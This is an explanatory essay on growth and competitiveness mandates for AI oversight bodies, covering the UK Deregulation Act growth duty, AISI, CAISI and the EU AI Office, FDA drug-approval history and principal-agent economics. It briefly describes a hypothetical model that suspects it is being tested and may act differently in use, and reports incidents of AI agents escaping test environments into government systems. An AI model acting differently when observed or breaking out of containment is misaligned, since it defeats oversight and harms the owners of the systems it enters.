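# Growth and competitiveness duties in the mandates of AI oversight bodies

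## What is a growth mandate, and which AI oversight bodies have one?

A growth mandate is an instruction to a public body to promote economic growth, innovation or national competitiveness, or at least to weigh them, in addition to its other work. Governments set up most safety regulators to prevent a particular harm, such as unsafe medicines or reactor leaks. Over the past decade or so, and most openly in Britain, they have also asked many of those regulators to consider the economic costs of their decisions. Governments have also given economic purposes to the public bodies that test and supervise advanced AI, the first of which dates from 2023, but the legal force of these purposes varies widely.

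Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI model and sends the responsible body evidence that it is safe. In the developer's tests, the model gave no useful help to people posing as would-be bioweapon makers. But outside testers had the model for only ten days, and in some of their trials its written reasoning included a statement that it was probably being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous or quite shown that it is safe. The government has told the officials who must decide to protect the public and to support growth. If they refuse, a useful product stays off the market for months while a foreign rival sells something similar. If they approve the model and are wrong, they may not be able to undo the harm.

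Would those officials need stronger evidence of danger before refusing than officials who had only the first instruction? That depends partly on what the second instruction legally requires and partly on how people behave under it, which can differ from what the law requires.

### The vocabulary of the decision

A body's *mandate* is the set of purposes, duties and powers that a law or a minister gives it. The mandate of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, includes the purpose of protecting people at work and the power to order dangerous work to stop. An *objective* is a result the body should aim for, such as a sound banking system. A *duty* is something the body must do, such as consulting the public before it makes a rule. A court can usually enforce a duty, but a regulator can miss an objective without breaking the law.

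A *have-regard duty*, one of the weaker kinds, requires officials to take a matter into account when they decide, but not to achieve a particular result. A council that must have regard to noise when it licenses a nightclub has to consider the effect on neighbours, but may still grant the licence. Lawmakers can also rank a body's aims by setting *primary and secondary objectives*. The body may then pursue the secondary objective only in ways compatible with the primary one. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, has the safety and soundness of those firms as a primary objective, and growth and international competitiveness as a secondary one. A *strategic steer*, which is softer still, is a minister's formal statement of the priorities that a regulator should take into account. In 2025 ministers gave one to the Competition and Markets Authority,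 Britain's competition regulator, and asked it to put growth and investment first.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which British government scientists were testing in October 2026, was one. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, and support each step with test results and a description of its safeguards. The side with the *burden of proof* loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A drug company has this burden for a new medicine, because it must show that the medicine is safe and effective before anyone may sell it. For an ordinary kitchen gadget, the burden is generally on the authorities, who must show a danger before they can order it withdrawn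 from sale.

Officials can make two kinds of mistake. A *false approval* allows something that proves too dangerous, as when the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which then crashed twice and killed 346 people. A *false refusal* blocks something that would have been safe enough, such as a model that hospitals would have used for years without incident. Officials hear about the disasters they approve, but false refusals are much harder to see, because the blocked product is never shown to be safe and the patients who would have benefited mostly do not know who they are. This is one of the better reasons for telling a regulator to consider growth.

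The size of the hidden cost is very uncertain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, draws on OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee translates this into an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That gain would come from adopting AI across the whole economy. Delaying one model for a few months would forfeit a small part of it, but nobody knows how small, particularly if similar models are already on sale.

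*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction, but the percentages alone don't establish the cause. Companies also stagger launches for commercial reasons, and in the British case no AI regulator had refused anything. A withheld model also counts as a false refusal only if it would have been safe.

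The *refusal threshold* is how much evidence of danger, or how large a gap in the proof of safety, it takes for a regulator to refuse approval in practice. An agency that refuses whenever it sees a 1% chance of catastrophe has a lower threshold than one that waits for 10%. The threshold is distinct from the burden of proof, which determines whether the developer must show safety or the regulator must show danger. In the example, the ten-day test and the model's suspicions about being tested may be reason enough to refuse if the developer bears the burden, but the model is released if the regulator bears it. A growth mandate could raise the threshold without changing the written rule on who bears the burden, for example if officials learn that the minister will summon them after a refusal but not after an approval.

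A growth duty could also leave the threshold for holding back a model unchanged, or even lower it. The MPs on the business committee argue that people will not take up AI they do not trust, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. If they are right, a regulator that cares about growth has its own reason to hold back a doubtful model. This seems right about growth over a decade but less clearly right about growth over the next quarter, so much depends on which a minister has in mind.

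### Where economic aims come from

A growth mandate is firmest when it is set in statute. The main British example is section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, usually known as the growth duty, which requires the regulators it covers to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. A minister cannot waive such a duty by letter, and a company that thinks a regulator has ignored it can go to court. However, the duty applies only to people who exercise a "regulatory function", so it does not cover a body that only tests AI models and reports what it finds.

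A statute can also set an economic aim for a whole regulatory regime. The purposes in Article 1 of the EU's AI Act include improving the single market, increasing the uptake of trustworthy AI, supporting innovation, and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The bodies that enforce the Act therefore take on both its economic and its protective aims.

Ministerial direction is the second source. Ministers can publish a steer, but they can also change who a body answers to, which may matter more than any document. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small Commerce Department unit that assesses new models. In the spring of 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*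 (2026). ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will now soften its findings out of deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Neither group can point to a published order telling the centre to put growth first, and direction of this sort is difficult to assess because outsiders cannot read it.

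British ministers have been more explicit, though mostly about the government's own aims. In September 2026 Narayan, the minister for AI, told the House of Commons that AI could drive "a new era of economic growth" and that seizing the opportunity required confidence in the technology (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A month later Narayan called protecting the public the government's "first responsibility" and ended with AI's potential as a driver of "good growth" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Read literally, the second statement puts safety first, but it is a statement to Parliament and contains no rule for officials whose evidence is inconclusive.

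Finally, there are the words a government uses to launch a body, including its name. In June 2025 Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The US Department of Commerce headed the announcement with the phrase "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" on its page *AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 the centre had changed its name again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which moves innovation ahead of standards. A name gives nobody grounds to sue, but it may affect who applies to work at the centre and what staff think their superiors want. The name alone is poor evidence of how the centre would judge a particular model.

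### Four bodies compared

The table shows the position in December 2026. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

| Body | Economic aim | Source of the aim | Can it stop a model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Security as a support for growth | Ministers' statements | No |
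| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | Innovation, US leadership | Founding statement and name | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Single market, AI uptake, innovation | Statute | Yes, through the Commission |
| Typical UK sector regulator | Regard to growth | Statute | No, only some uses in its sector |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, comes closest to the deciding body in the example. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but developers do not need its approval before releasing one.

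Sector regulators have the clearest growth duties but the narrowest reach. Britain has relied on them instead of a dedicated AI law, as City AM noted in *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The medicines regulator, for example, can keep an AI diagnostic tool out of hospitals but cannot stop the sale of the general-purpose model the tool is built on.

CAISI has no power to stop a model, but in June 2026 other government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangements as a de facto licensing system, although the testing framework is officially voluntary. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework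 for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public does not know what refusal threshold it contains, if any. ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that it had no permanent head. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, a unit that can run few tests will seldom produce the proof, whatever its founding statement says about innovation.

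The OECD's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) classifies AISI as an advisory body, though it is easy to mistake for a regulator because it examines models before and after their release. The business committee states that AISI "is not a regulator" and lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework. Another gap is the absence of defined risk thresholds, which leaves ministers with no agreed standard for applying AISI's findings.

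AISI has access to models because developers allow it. In 2024 a different committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. Access was still being negotiated in October 2026, when Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent recent weeks working with the companies and with Washington to keep it. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published by the Cabinet Office the same day, included the minister's message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." A legal rule to that effect would put the burden of proof on the developer, but this is an appeal, and the developer judges whether its own controls are adequate.

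A question about AISI's refusal threshold may therefore be about the threshold AISI would apply if Parliament gave it powers. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced them by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). That month, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies, demand tests and sanction those that do not comply, though Smith is a critic of the clause and may be giving it the broadest possible reading. Even on that reading, the government would hold the power, and AISI would have no independent power to refuse a release.

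The question may instead be about how sure AISI's scientists must be before they advise a minister or the developer that a model should not be released. That threshold can also shift over time. A growth mandate might raise it, but so might AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill, since a developer that dislikes the advice can decline to share its next model. If AISI did seem reluctant to give an unwelcome warning, outsiders would struggle to tell which of the two was responsible.

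## What does the UK growth duty require of a regulator?

Britain's growth duty requires regulators to have regard to economic growth. Parliament set it out in sections 108 to 110 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, which together fill little more than a page.

### The words of the Act

Under section 108(1), anyone exercising a regulatory function that ministers have listed must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". This requires a regulator to consider growth, but not to achieve it. A regulator that weighs growth before deciding has complied even if its decision reduces growth, while one that never considers growth has broken the law whatever the effect of its decision.

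Section 108(2) bears more directly on refusals. In performing the duty, a regulator must consider how important it is for growth that "regulatory action is taken only when it is needed" and that any action is proportionate. This is a duty to consider the importance of such restraint, not a ban on unnecessary action. The difference is probably small in practice, because most regulators must already have regard to much the same principles under older legislation.

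The Act does not define "needed". Suppose a listed regulator had the power to refuse the AI model from the previous section, which nobody has shown to be either dangerous or safe. The developer would argue that refusal is not needed because nobody has found a danger. The regulator would reply that the need depends on the job Parliament gave it, so if its own statute allows only models that a developer has shown to be safe, unresolved doubt is enough to justify refusal. The regulator's reading seems better, because nothing in section 108 changes the test in another statute. The burden of proof therefore stays where the regulator's own legislation puts it.

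The developer might have a stronger argument on proportionality. If the regulator could let the developer release the model to a few hundred vetted customers while testing continued, it would have to explain why it refused outright.

Under section 109, a minister specifies by order which regulatory functions the duty applies to, after consulting the regulators concerned, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order. If Parliament created an AI regulator, ministers could therefore bring it under the growth duty without another Act. An order cannot cover devolved functions in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the duty does not apply to the conduct of court proceedings.

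Section 110 lets ministers issue guidance on how to perform the duty, again with the approval of both Houses. Regulators must also have regard to this guidance.

### What a court would ask

A company that thinks a regulator has ignored the duty can apply for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made a good decision. English judges have interpreted "have regard" largely in cases about other statutes. In *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), the House of Lords held that a planning authority must consider the matters the law makes relevant, but can decide how much weight to give each one. It may give a relevant matter no weight at all if that choice is rational.

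Officials have to consider growth properly. In *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), about post office closures and disabled customers, the High Court held that a public body must carry out such a duty in substance and with an open mind, not just tick boxes. The statute in that case required "due regard", which is slightly stronger than the wording of section 108, so a court might ask a little less of a regulator under the growth duty.

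A judge reviewing a regulator's refusal to approve an AI model would probably ask whether the officials considered the duty when they decided, or only after the developer's lawyers wrote to them. The judge would look for evidence that they had considered the cost to the wider economy and measures short of refusal, and for a rational explanation of why the danger outweighed the cost. If the officials had recorded this reasoning in a few careful pages, their decision would be hard to challenge successfully. If they lost, the court would usually order them to decide again, and they could refuse a second time with better reasons. Judges must also generally withhold a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error.

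The law requires a regulator to keep a fuller record of its reasoning when it refuses approval, but not to have stronger evidence of danger. This burden is uneven because a developer whose model is held up has the money and the motive to sue, whereas people put at risk by an approval would get little help from section 108 and would have to rely on the regulator's protective duties. Officials who know that refusals end up in court more often than approvals may start to avoid borderline refusals, even though the statute does not require them to. Judges would have little occasion to notice this change.

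### When growth and protection conflict

The UK government's *Growth Duty* (2024), the statutory guidance that ministers issued on 21 May 2024, is the fullest official account of how to balance growth and protection. Its central statement is that regulators should not use the duty to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections". Ministers left regulators to judge which protections are necessary, describing them as independent and best placed to balance their own duties. A regulator may consider growth and conclude that another duty takes precedence. It may also depart from a passage of the guidance if it properly concludes that other considerations outweigh it, though it should record its reasons.

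In much of the guidance, ministers play down the conflict between growth and protection. They argue that healthy, well-protected people are more productive and that consumers try new products more readily when they trust the rules. They also define growth to cover the whole British economy over the medium to long term. By that measure, an accident that put hospitals and banks off AI for years would matter far more than a developer's lost sales this quarter.

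In other passages, which favour approval, ministers suggest that a regulator can use the duty to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that it would otherwise have discounted. Public bodies may normally weigh only what is relevant to their statutory purposes, so an agency whose statute mentioned only safety could get into legal trouble for approving a product because it was good for exports. Section 108 permits regulators to consider growth. Officials who want to approve a product in a close case can therefore cite growth as a reason, although the section does not make an unsafe product lawful.

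The guidance also lists regulating the application of a technology, instead of the technology itself, as a sign that a regulator supports innovation. Refusing a general-purpose model means regulating the technology. A regulator that followed this advice would leave the model on sale and restrict particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. That works well for many risks but badly for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because that person would not ask for permission. The regulator could depart from the advice and record why, but this advice is harder to reconcile with a power to refuse frontier models than anything else in the guidance.

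### From the first list to the Action Plan

Section 108 came into force on 9 March 2017, and the first order listing regulators took effect on 29 March. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) counts at least ten cross-government initiatives since 2005 to cut the cost of regulation in support of growth. The Act does not require regulators to report on growth, but the UK government says on its *Growth duty* page (2017, updated 2024) that it expects them to report against a set of metrics.

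The first list left out three large economic regulators: Ofcom for communications, Ofgem for energy and Ofwat for water. On 23 April 2024, Kevin Hollinrake, then a business minister, asked MPs to approve an order adding them (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Draft Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) (Amendment) Order 2024*, 2024). They came under the duty in May, except when they use the competition powers they share with the Competition and Markets Authority. Of the three, Ofcom matters most for AI because it enforces the online safety law, which covers some chatbots.

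In March 2025 the Treasury said British regulation had "become too risk averse" (Local Government Lawyer, *Regulators should have greater "political cover" under plans to overhaul regulatory system*, 2026) and published its Regulation Action Plan. In the plan, the government promised to cut businesses' administrative costs from regulation by a quarter before the end of the Parliament. A ministerial statement in October 2025 put those costs at £22.4 billion a year and the target saving at £5.6 billion (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On the same day, the business department promised a stronger growth duty, a public dashboard for companies to track regulators' performance, and more independent reviews of the main regulators (Regulation Tomorrow, *The government announces stronger duty for regulators to prioritise growth*, 2025).

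None of this altered section 108, but ministers began to watch regulators more closely. By July 2026, when the UK government published its *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report*, ministers had led performance reviews of every key regulator, and the reviews were to continue twice a year. Ministers had also agreed "Growth Goals" with individual regulators. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, is to publish guidance on how safety law applies to AI and robotics, which should help businesses without loosening any rule.

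A chief executive who has to review growth targets with a minister every six months has a more immediate reason to care about growth than section 108 provides. It is less obvious that this favours approvals, because much of the pressure is for speed, and a regulator can improve its figures by refusing quickly as well as by approving quickly. But when a frontier model's safety is in doubt, the safest decision may be to wait for more tests, which would worsen those figures.

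### The data protection regulator

Parliament took a different approach with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, including when developers use personal data to train models. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the Office the principal objective of securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promoting public trust in its use. The regulator must also have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition where these seem relevant, along with crime prevention, public and national security, and the needs of children. The growth duty in section 108 applies separately, and the regulator must prepare a strategy for meeting all these duties.

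While the bill was in Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes tried to tie the regulator's economic duty explicitly to section 108. He argued in *Amendment 38* that clear limits would protect the regulator's independence. The EU requires an independent supervisor before it issues an "adequacy decision", which lets personal data flow freely from Europe to another country. If the EU concluded that the pursuit of growth had compromised the British regulator's independence, businesses could lose that free flow, so too strong a growth mandate might harm growth.

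The 2025 provisions put protection first more clearly than section 108 does, because they make protection the objective and innovation a matter to consider. If a developer had trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the model's contribution to innovation would not make the training lawful. The regulator could still consider innovation when choosing between a warning, a fine and an order to stop.

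### The Regulating for Growth Bill

On 12 May 2026, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee published *Time is money*. According to MLex's *UK regulators lack clarity on growth mandate* (2026), the report found that regulators might fail to support growth as ministers wanted because of unclear guidance, legislative constraints and competing duties. The committee's chair, Baroness Hayter, said that the government itself must make the difficult decisions about how regulators should balance growth with their other responsibilities (FOW, 2026).

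Ministers had told regulators that they were the best judges of the balance, but the peers were in effect asking ministers to make some of those judgements themselves. They also wanted ministers to give regulators "political cover" for taking more risk. Such cover would influence a regulator's threshold for refusing approval more than anything in section 108. An official who approves a product that later kills someone will not escape blame by having had regard to growth. If a minister had publicly promised to share the blame, the official might well approve on weaker evidence of safety.

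The UK government responded with the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen the growth duty for a list of leading regulators, including Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, according to *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). The bill would also give ministers a statutory power to issue strategic steers, require regulators to report on growth, and create powers to relax rules temporarily for trials of new products. In its July progress report, the government added that regulators would have to "actively support economic growth" alongside their core responsibilities.

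If those words become law, a judge could ask what a regulator did to support growth actively, as well as what it considered, which is the question under a have-regard duty. Much would depend on how the bill ranked growth against safety. The briefing notes call for a clear mandate to "prioritise growth", but a page later they insist that regulators must continue to prioritise their core duties. If the bill put the core duties first, a refusal on safety grounds would be about as secure as it is now. If it listed both without ranking them, a disappointed developer would have a new argument against a refusal, and a regulator's lawyers might advise against refusing where the evidence was thin.

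The steers could matter as much as the duty, because they would let ministers define what growth means for each regulator. The government intends them to replace its uniform guidance. A minister could tell an AI regulator that growth means getting the newest models into British companies quickly, or that it means building a lasting reputation for safe AI. The two definitions would lead to different decisions about a model whose safety is in doubt. Both Houses must approve guidance under section 110, but the briefing notes do not say whether they would also have to approve a steer.

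The bill then passed to a new government under Andy Burnham, which kept it but was in no hurry. In September the chancellor, John Healey, said that the trial powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). On 25 November Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still called the bill "proposed", so ministers had apparently not introduced it by then. Without a published clause, the strength of the new duty can be judged only from ministers' descriptions. Both the September announcement and the November article describe the bill by its trial powers. Ministers may find delivery robots easier to promote than a statutory duty, or the duty may have become a lower priority.

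The government moved faster on changes that didn't need an Act. At the October Budget, Healey restored the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit for cutting red tape that had operated under an earlier Labour government. William Sargent, its chair from 2005 to 2009, returned to the post in November. The unit reports jointly to the Treasury and the prime minister's office. Its target is the £5.6 billion cut in administrative costs, of which the government had secured a little over £2 billion by the Budget. These are the costs of filling in forms and reporting, and a regulator can simplify its forms without approving anything it would otherwise have refused.

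Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, called for such a unit the same month, but they want the government to go further and control "policy costs", meaning the cost of doing what the rules require. For an AI developer, the paperwork about a safety test is an administrative cost and the test itself is a policy cost. Kingman and Vadera would hold total regulatory costs flat across the Parliament, so ministers who wanted to make testing of frontier models compulsory would have to cut regulatory costs elsewhere. This limit would affect whether anyone had the power to refuse a model.

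### Would one more duty change anything?

The government wants the stronger duty because it believes British regulation is too complex, slow and risk-averse, and that this harms the public in ways regulators do not see. The King's Speech notes give a medical example. Over the past year nearly 750,000 patients' scans went unreported for more than four weeks, and every four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%. AI could help to read the scans, so patients could die if a regulator kept a good diagnostic tool out of hospitals.

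This is a serious argument about false refusals, but the example only partly supports it. The notes attribute the backlog to a shortage of radiologists, not to any regulator's decision. They also report that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders are considering moving abroad because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints", but a growth duty can do nothing about a shortage of capital. The better evidence for the government is that only around one in five businesses think regulators support innovation or understand their business well enough to give tailored advice. However, this figure measures the opinions of businesses, which have an interest in the answer.

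*The Regulating For Growth Bill* (Carr, 2026) accepts most of the diagnosis but opposes the growth duty. Carr spent three years developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators and welcomes the trial powers, but objects that the duty is added to all the others a regulator has. The business department tried to count the duties of Natural England, which looks after wildlife and landscapes, and gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr that they had so many duties they could do more or less what they liked, because some duty would always justify it. Carr argues that most regulators already support growth as far as their other duties and budgets allow, so a new Act giving growth even more importance will not change many decisions, and would remove duties instead.

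The objection that the growth duty has little influence among a regulator's many other duties is persuasive for Natural England. It is weaker against the reporting requirements and ministerial reviews, which can change behaviour even where the duty alone would not. Carr also accepts that the duty might make some regulators less averse to risk, and that steers might do so on particular issues in fields such as food safety and building safety. Regulators in those fields most resemble one deciding whether a dangerous model can be released.

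Parliament might give a new AI regulator three or four duties rather than 400, and a duty to support growth actively would then be a large part of its mandate. Its officials would have no long record of decisions showing how much weight to give growth, so they would probably pay close attention to the first steer a minister sent them.

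## Should a safety regulator have an economic aim at all?

The main argument for giving a safety regulator an economic aim is that it will otherwise refuse too many products. An official who approves a dangerous product may have to face a committee of politicians, but one who blocks a good product seldom has to explain anything, because that mistake is so hard to see. Most people in that job would tend to refuse, and a purely protective mandate gives them little reason to approve more.

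### What caution cost American patients

The classic evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. In the 1970s its commissioner, Schmidt, said that the agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent that nobody there had tried to count them. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes the remark and describes one FDA official who distrusted the drug companies and had the power to block heart drugs. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972.

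Congress had tightened the rules in 1962, requiring companies to show that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. It did so after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in several countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market because she judged that its maker had not tested it adequately. There is similar doubt about whether the AI model in the earlier example has been tested adequately.

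In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what this law had cost patients, starting with how much waste it had prevented. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have bought a new drug eagerly at first and then cut back as they learned it did not work. Peltzman used prices and market shares to estimate demand for new drugs soon after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that doctors had bought few useless drugs, so the law had little waste to prevent.

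The costs looked larger. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, and Peltzman attributed a substantial part of the fall to the law. He estimated that the law saved patients roughly $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. By his estimate, it also cost them $300–400 million a year in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year. He was more tentative about safety, but thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major new treatments sooner.

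Senator Gaylord Nelson questioned Peltzman at a hostile hearing that year. FDA officials had already testified that the fall in new drugs began before 1962, which Peltzman had allowed for in his model, and that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, which he disputed. Nelson had a better objection to Peltzman's method of measuring a drug's worth by how much of it doctors bought. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. If doctors are slow to notice that a drug is useless, demand will still be high after four years and Peltzman's figures will not include the waste.

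Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, named two heart drugs sold in Britain. The maker of one of them, practolol, withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes, so this example of a false refusal now looks more like a correct one.

The pharmacologist William Wardell made the case in terms that FDA officials found easier to accept. He compared the medicines available in Britain and the US drug by drug, and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their government's greater caution. FDA managers had by then started to clear the bottlenecks, though nobody had given the agency an economic aim, and in 1974 Wardell told senators that it had improved markedly. A false refusal in medicine mostly harms people's health or shortens their lives, and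 an agency responsible for public health already has a reason to care about that.

Parliament might tell an AI regulator only to prevent catastrophic misuse. The regulator would then have no duty to consider the harm to a hospital that had to do without a useful model. The argument for a second aim besides safety is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs, though that aim could be public benefit instead of growth.

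Refusing to approve a product can itself make people less safe. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. He also argues that assessments of the FDA must count the people who turn to unapproved and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait. Customers who cannot get a frontier model may similarly turn to a downloadable one with weaker safeguards, and even a regulator concerned only with safety should want to know how many would.

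### The British case for counting costs

Kingman and Vadera extend the argument from single products to regulation in general. Ministers face constant pressure to regulate, but the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services, not on any department's budget, so regulation can look free to ministers. The smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. Kingman and Vadera also point out that the number of words in force in Acts of Parliament rose by around 80% between 2000 and 2020, though this is a crude measure, since a long Act may cost less to comply with than a short one.

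None of their four main proposals is a growth duty. They want the government to measure what its rules cost, and they want ministers to defend proportionate risk-taking. They also want regulators to have simpler duties, which is hard to reconcile with giving each regulator another duty.

A regulator that has to count costs should also explain its decisions better. Seidman recounts that at the Nelson hearings an FDA witness objected to Peltzman's analysis, saying the agency had no way to price a human life or a child's missing limbs. Agency officials still declared that the benefits of their system were worth the cost, without measuring either. If the law had required an estimate, senators could have argued about the numbers and Peltzman could have shown where his differed. An AI regulator could likewise publish what it expected a six-month delay to cost and why it accepted that cost. But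 this argument supports a duty to estimate and publish costs, which a legislature can impose without telling the regulator to promote growth or competitiveness.

### How a second aim changes the work

Much of the case against an economic aim comes from economists. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. If the employer rewards the measurable task, the worker does more of it and neglects the rest, and a bigger reward makes the neglect worse. This helps explain why an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary even when part of the work can be measured well.

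Suppose a team of officials has ten working days for each AI model, which it can spend on looking for hidden dangers or on speeding up the decision. The first five days of testing are worth 6 points each to the public, and the first five days spent on speed are worth 4 points each. Any further day on either is worth 1 point. The team does best by splitting its time equally, which yields 30 points from testing and 20 from speed.

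Then ministers start to review decision times. They cannot see how thorough the tests are, so the team moves three days from testing to speed. The value of its work on speed rises from 20 to 23, and ministers see a 15% improvement. But the value of its testing falls from 30 to 12, so the total value to the public falls from 50 to 35.

The growth that results from a single decision is hard to measure, so decision times, which are easy to measure, tend to be used instead. Whether this leads to too many approvals depends on which errors people can see. Drug injuries were visible and senators held hearings about them, so FDA officials concentrated on avoiding injuries and neglected speed. The same model can therefore support a growth aim where officials are already held accountable mainly for accidents.

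However, the catastrophes that people fear from frontier models are rare, so a regulator could test carelessly for years and still have an excellent record. Its visible results would mostly concern speed, and a growth aim would push it further toward speed. For more frequent harms, such as cyberattacks, AI may be closer to the drug case.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard for the sake of their reputations. In the model, having several missions weakens this incentive, especially when they are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is really pursuing. If a regulator with one aim does badly, people can reasonably doubt its managers' ability. If it also has an economic aim, the managers can blame an accident on their duty to support growth and a delay on their duty to protect the public,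 so outsiders struggle to tell bad work from a different choice of priorities.

The former heads of Ofwat and Ofgem described much the same problem when they told Carr that some duty would always justify what they wanted to do. A public ranking of the aims would reduce this problem. Without a ranking, politicians may give the agency less autonomy, as the model predicts.

### American agencies with mixed jobs

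In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) tested whether US agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse. The White House budget office had rated almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency a score out of 100 for how far it had achieved its goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
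| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The gap of about nine points between mixed agencies and the rest remained after Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leaning. Adjusting for political leaning matters because President George W. Bush's officials gave higher scores to agencies with more conservative views.

These figures are only indirect evidence about growth mandates. Carrigan counted an agency as mixed if it had any non-regulatory programme alongside a regulatory one, and the former might just hand out grants or pay for research. A high score also means an agency met its goals, which is different from refusing the right products.

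Carrigan found that mixed agencies did both jobs about equally badly, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on everything else. This doesn't fit the usual argument of people who blame mixed mandates for disasters, which is that the other job crowds out regulation. Staff at mixed agencies were a little less likely to feel sure how their work served the agency's goals, but this explained only part of the gap between mixed agencies and others.

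Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore oil fields, collected the revenue and regulated the safety of drilling. The Obama administration broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, because it thought these missions conflicted. Carrigan found that the revenue collectors worked in a different part of the country and had little effect on safety regulation.

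Carrigan attributes the agency's emphasis on production mainly to presidents, Congress and the public, who from the mid-1990s wanted more oil from American waters, although the leasing and safety staff did work closely together. A regulator with only a safety aim would probably have faced much of that pressure too. There was little warning in the agency's record, because offshore spills had stayed at historically low levels until its last year.

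The government had originally put leasing and safety in one agency because two earlier bodies had failed to coordinate them. In a 2017 book, also called *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan argues that combining even conflicting goals can work better than dividing them because it can improve coordination. An AI regulator might benefit similarly if staff who help companies adopt AI pass on what they learn about how people actually use it.

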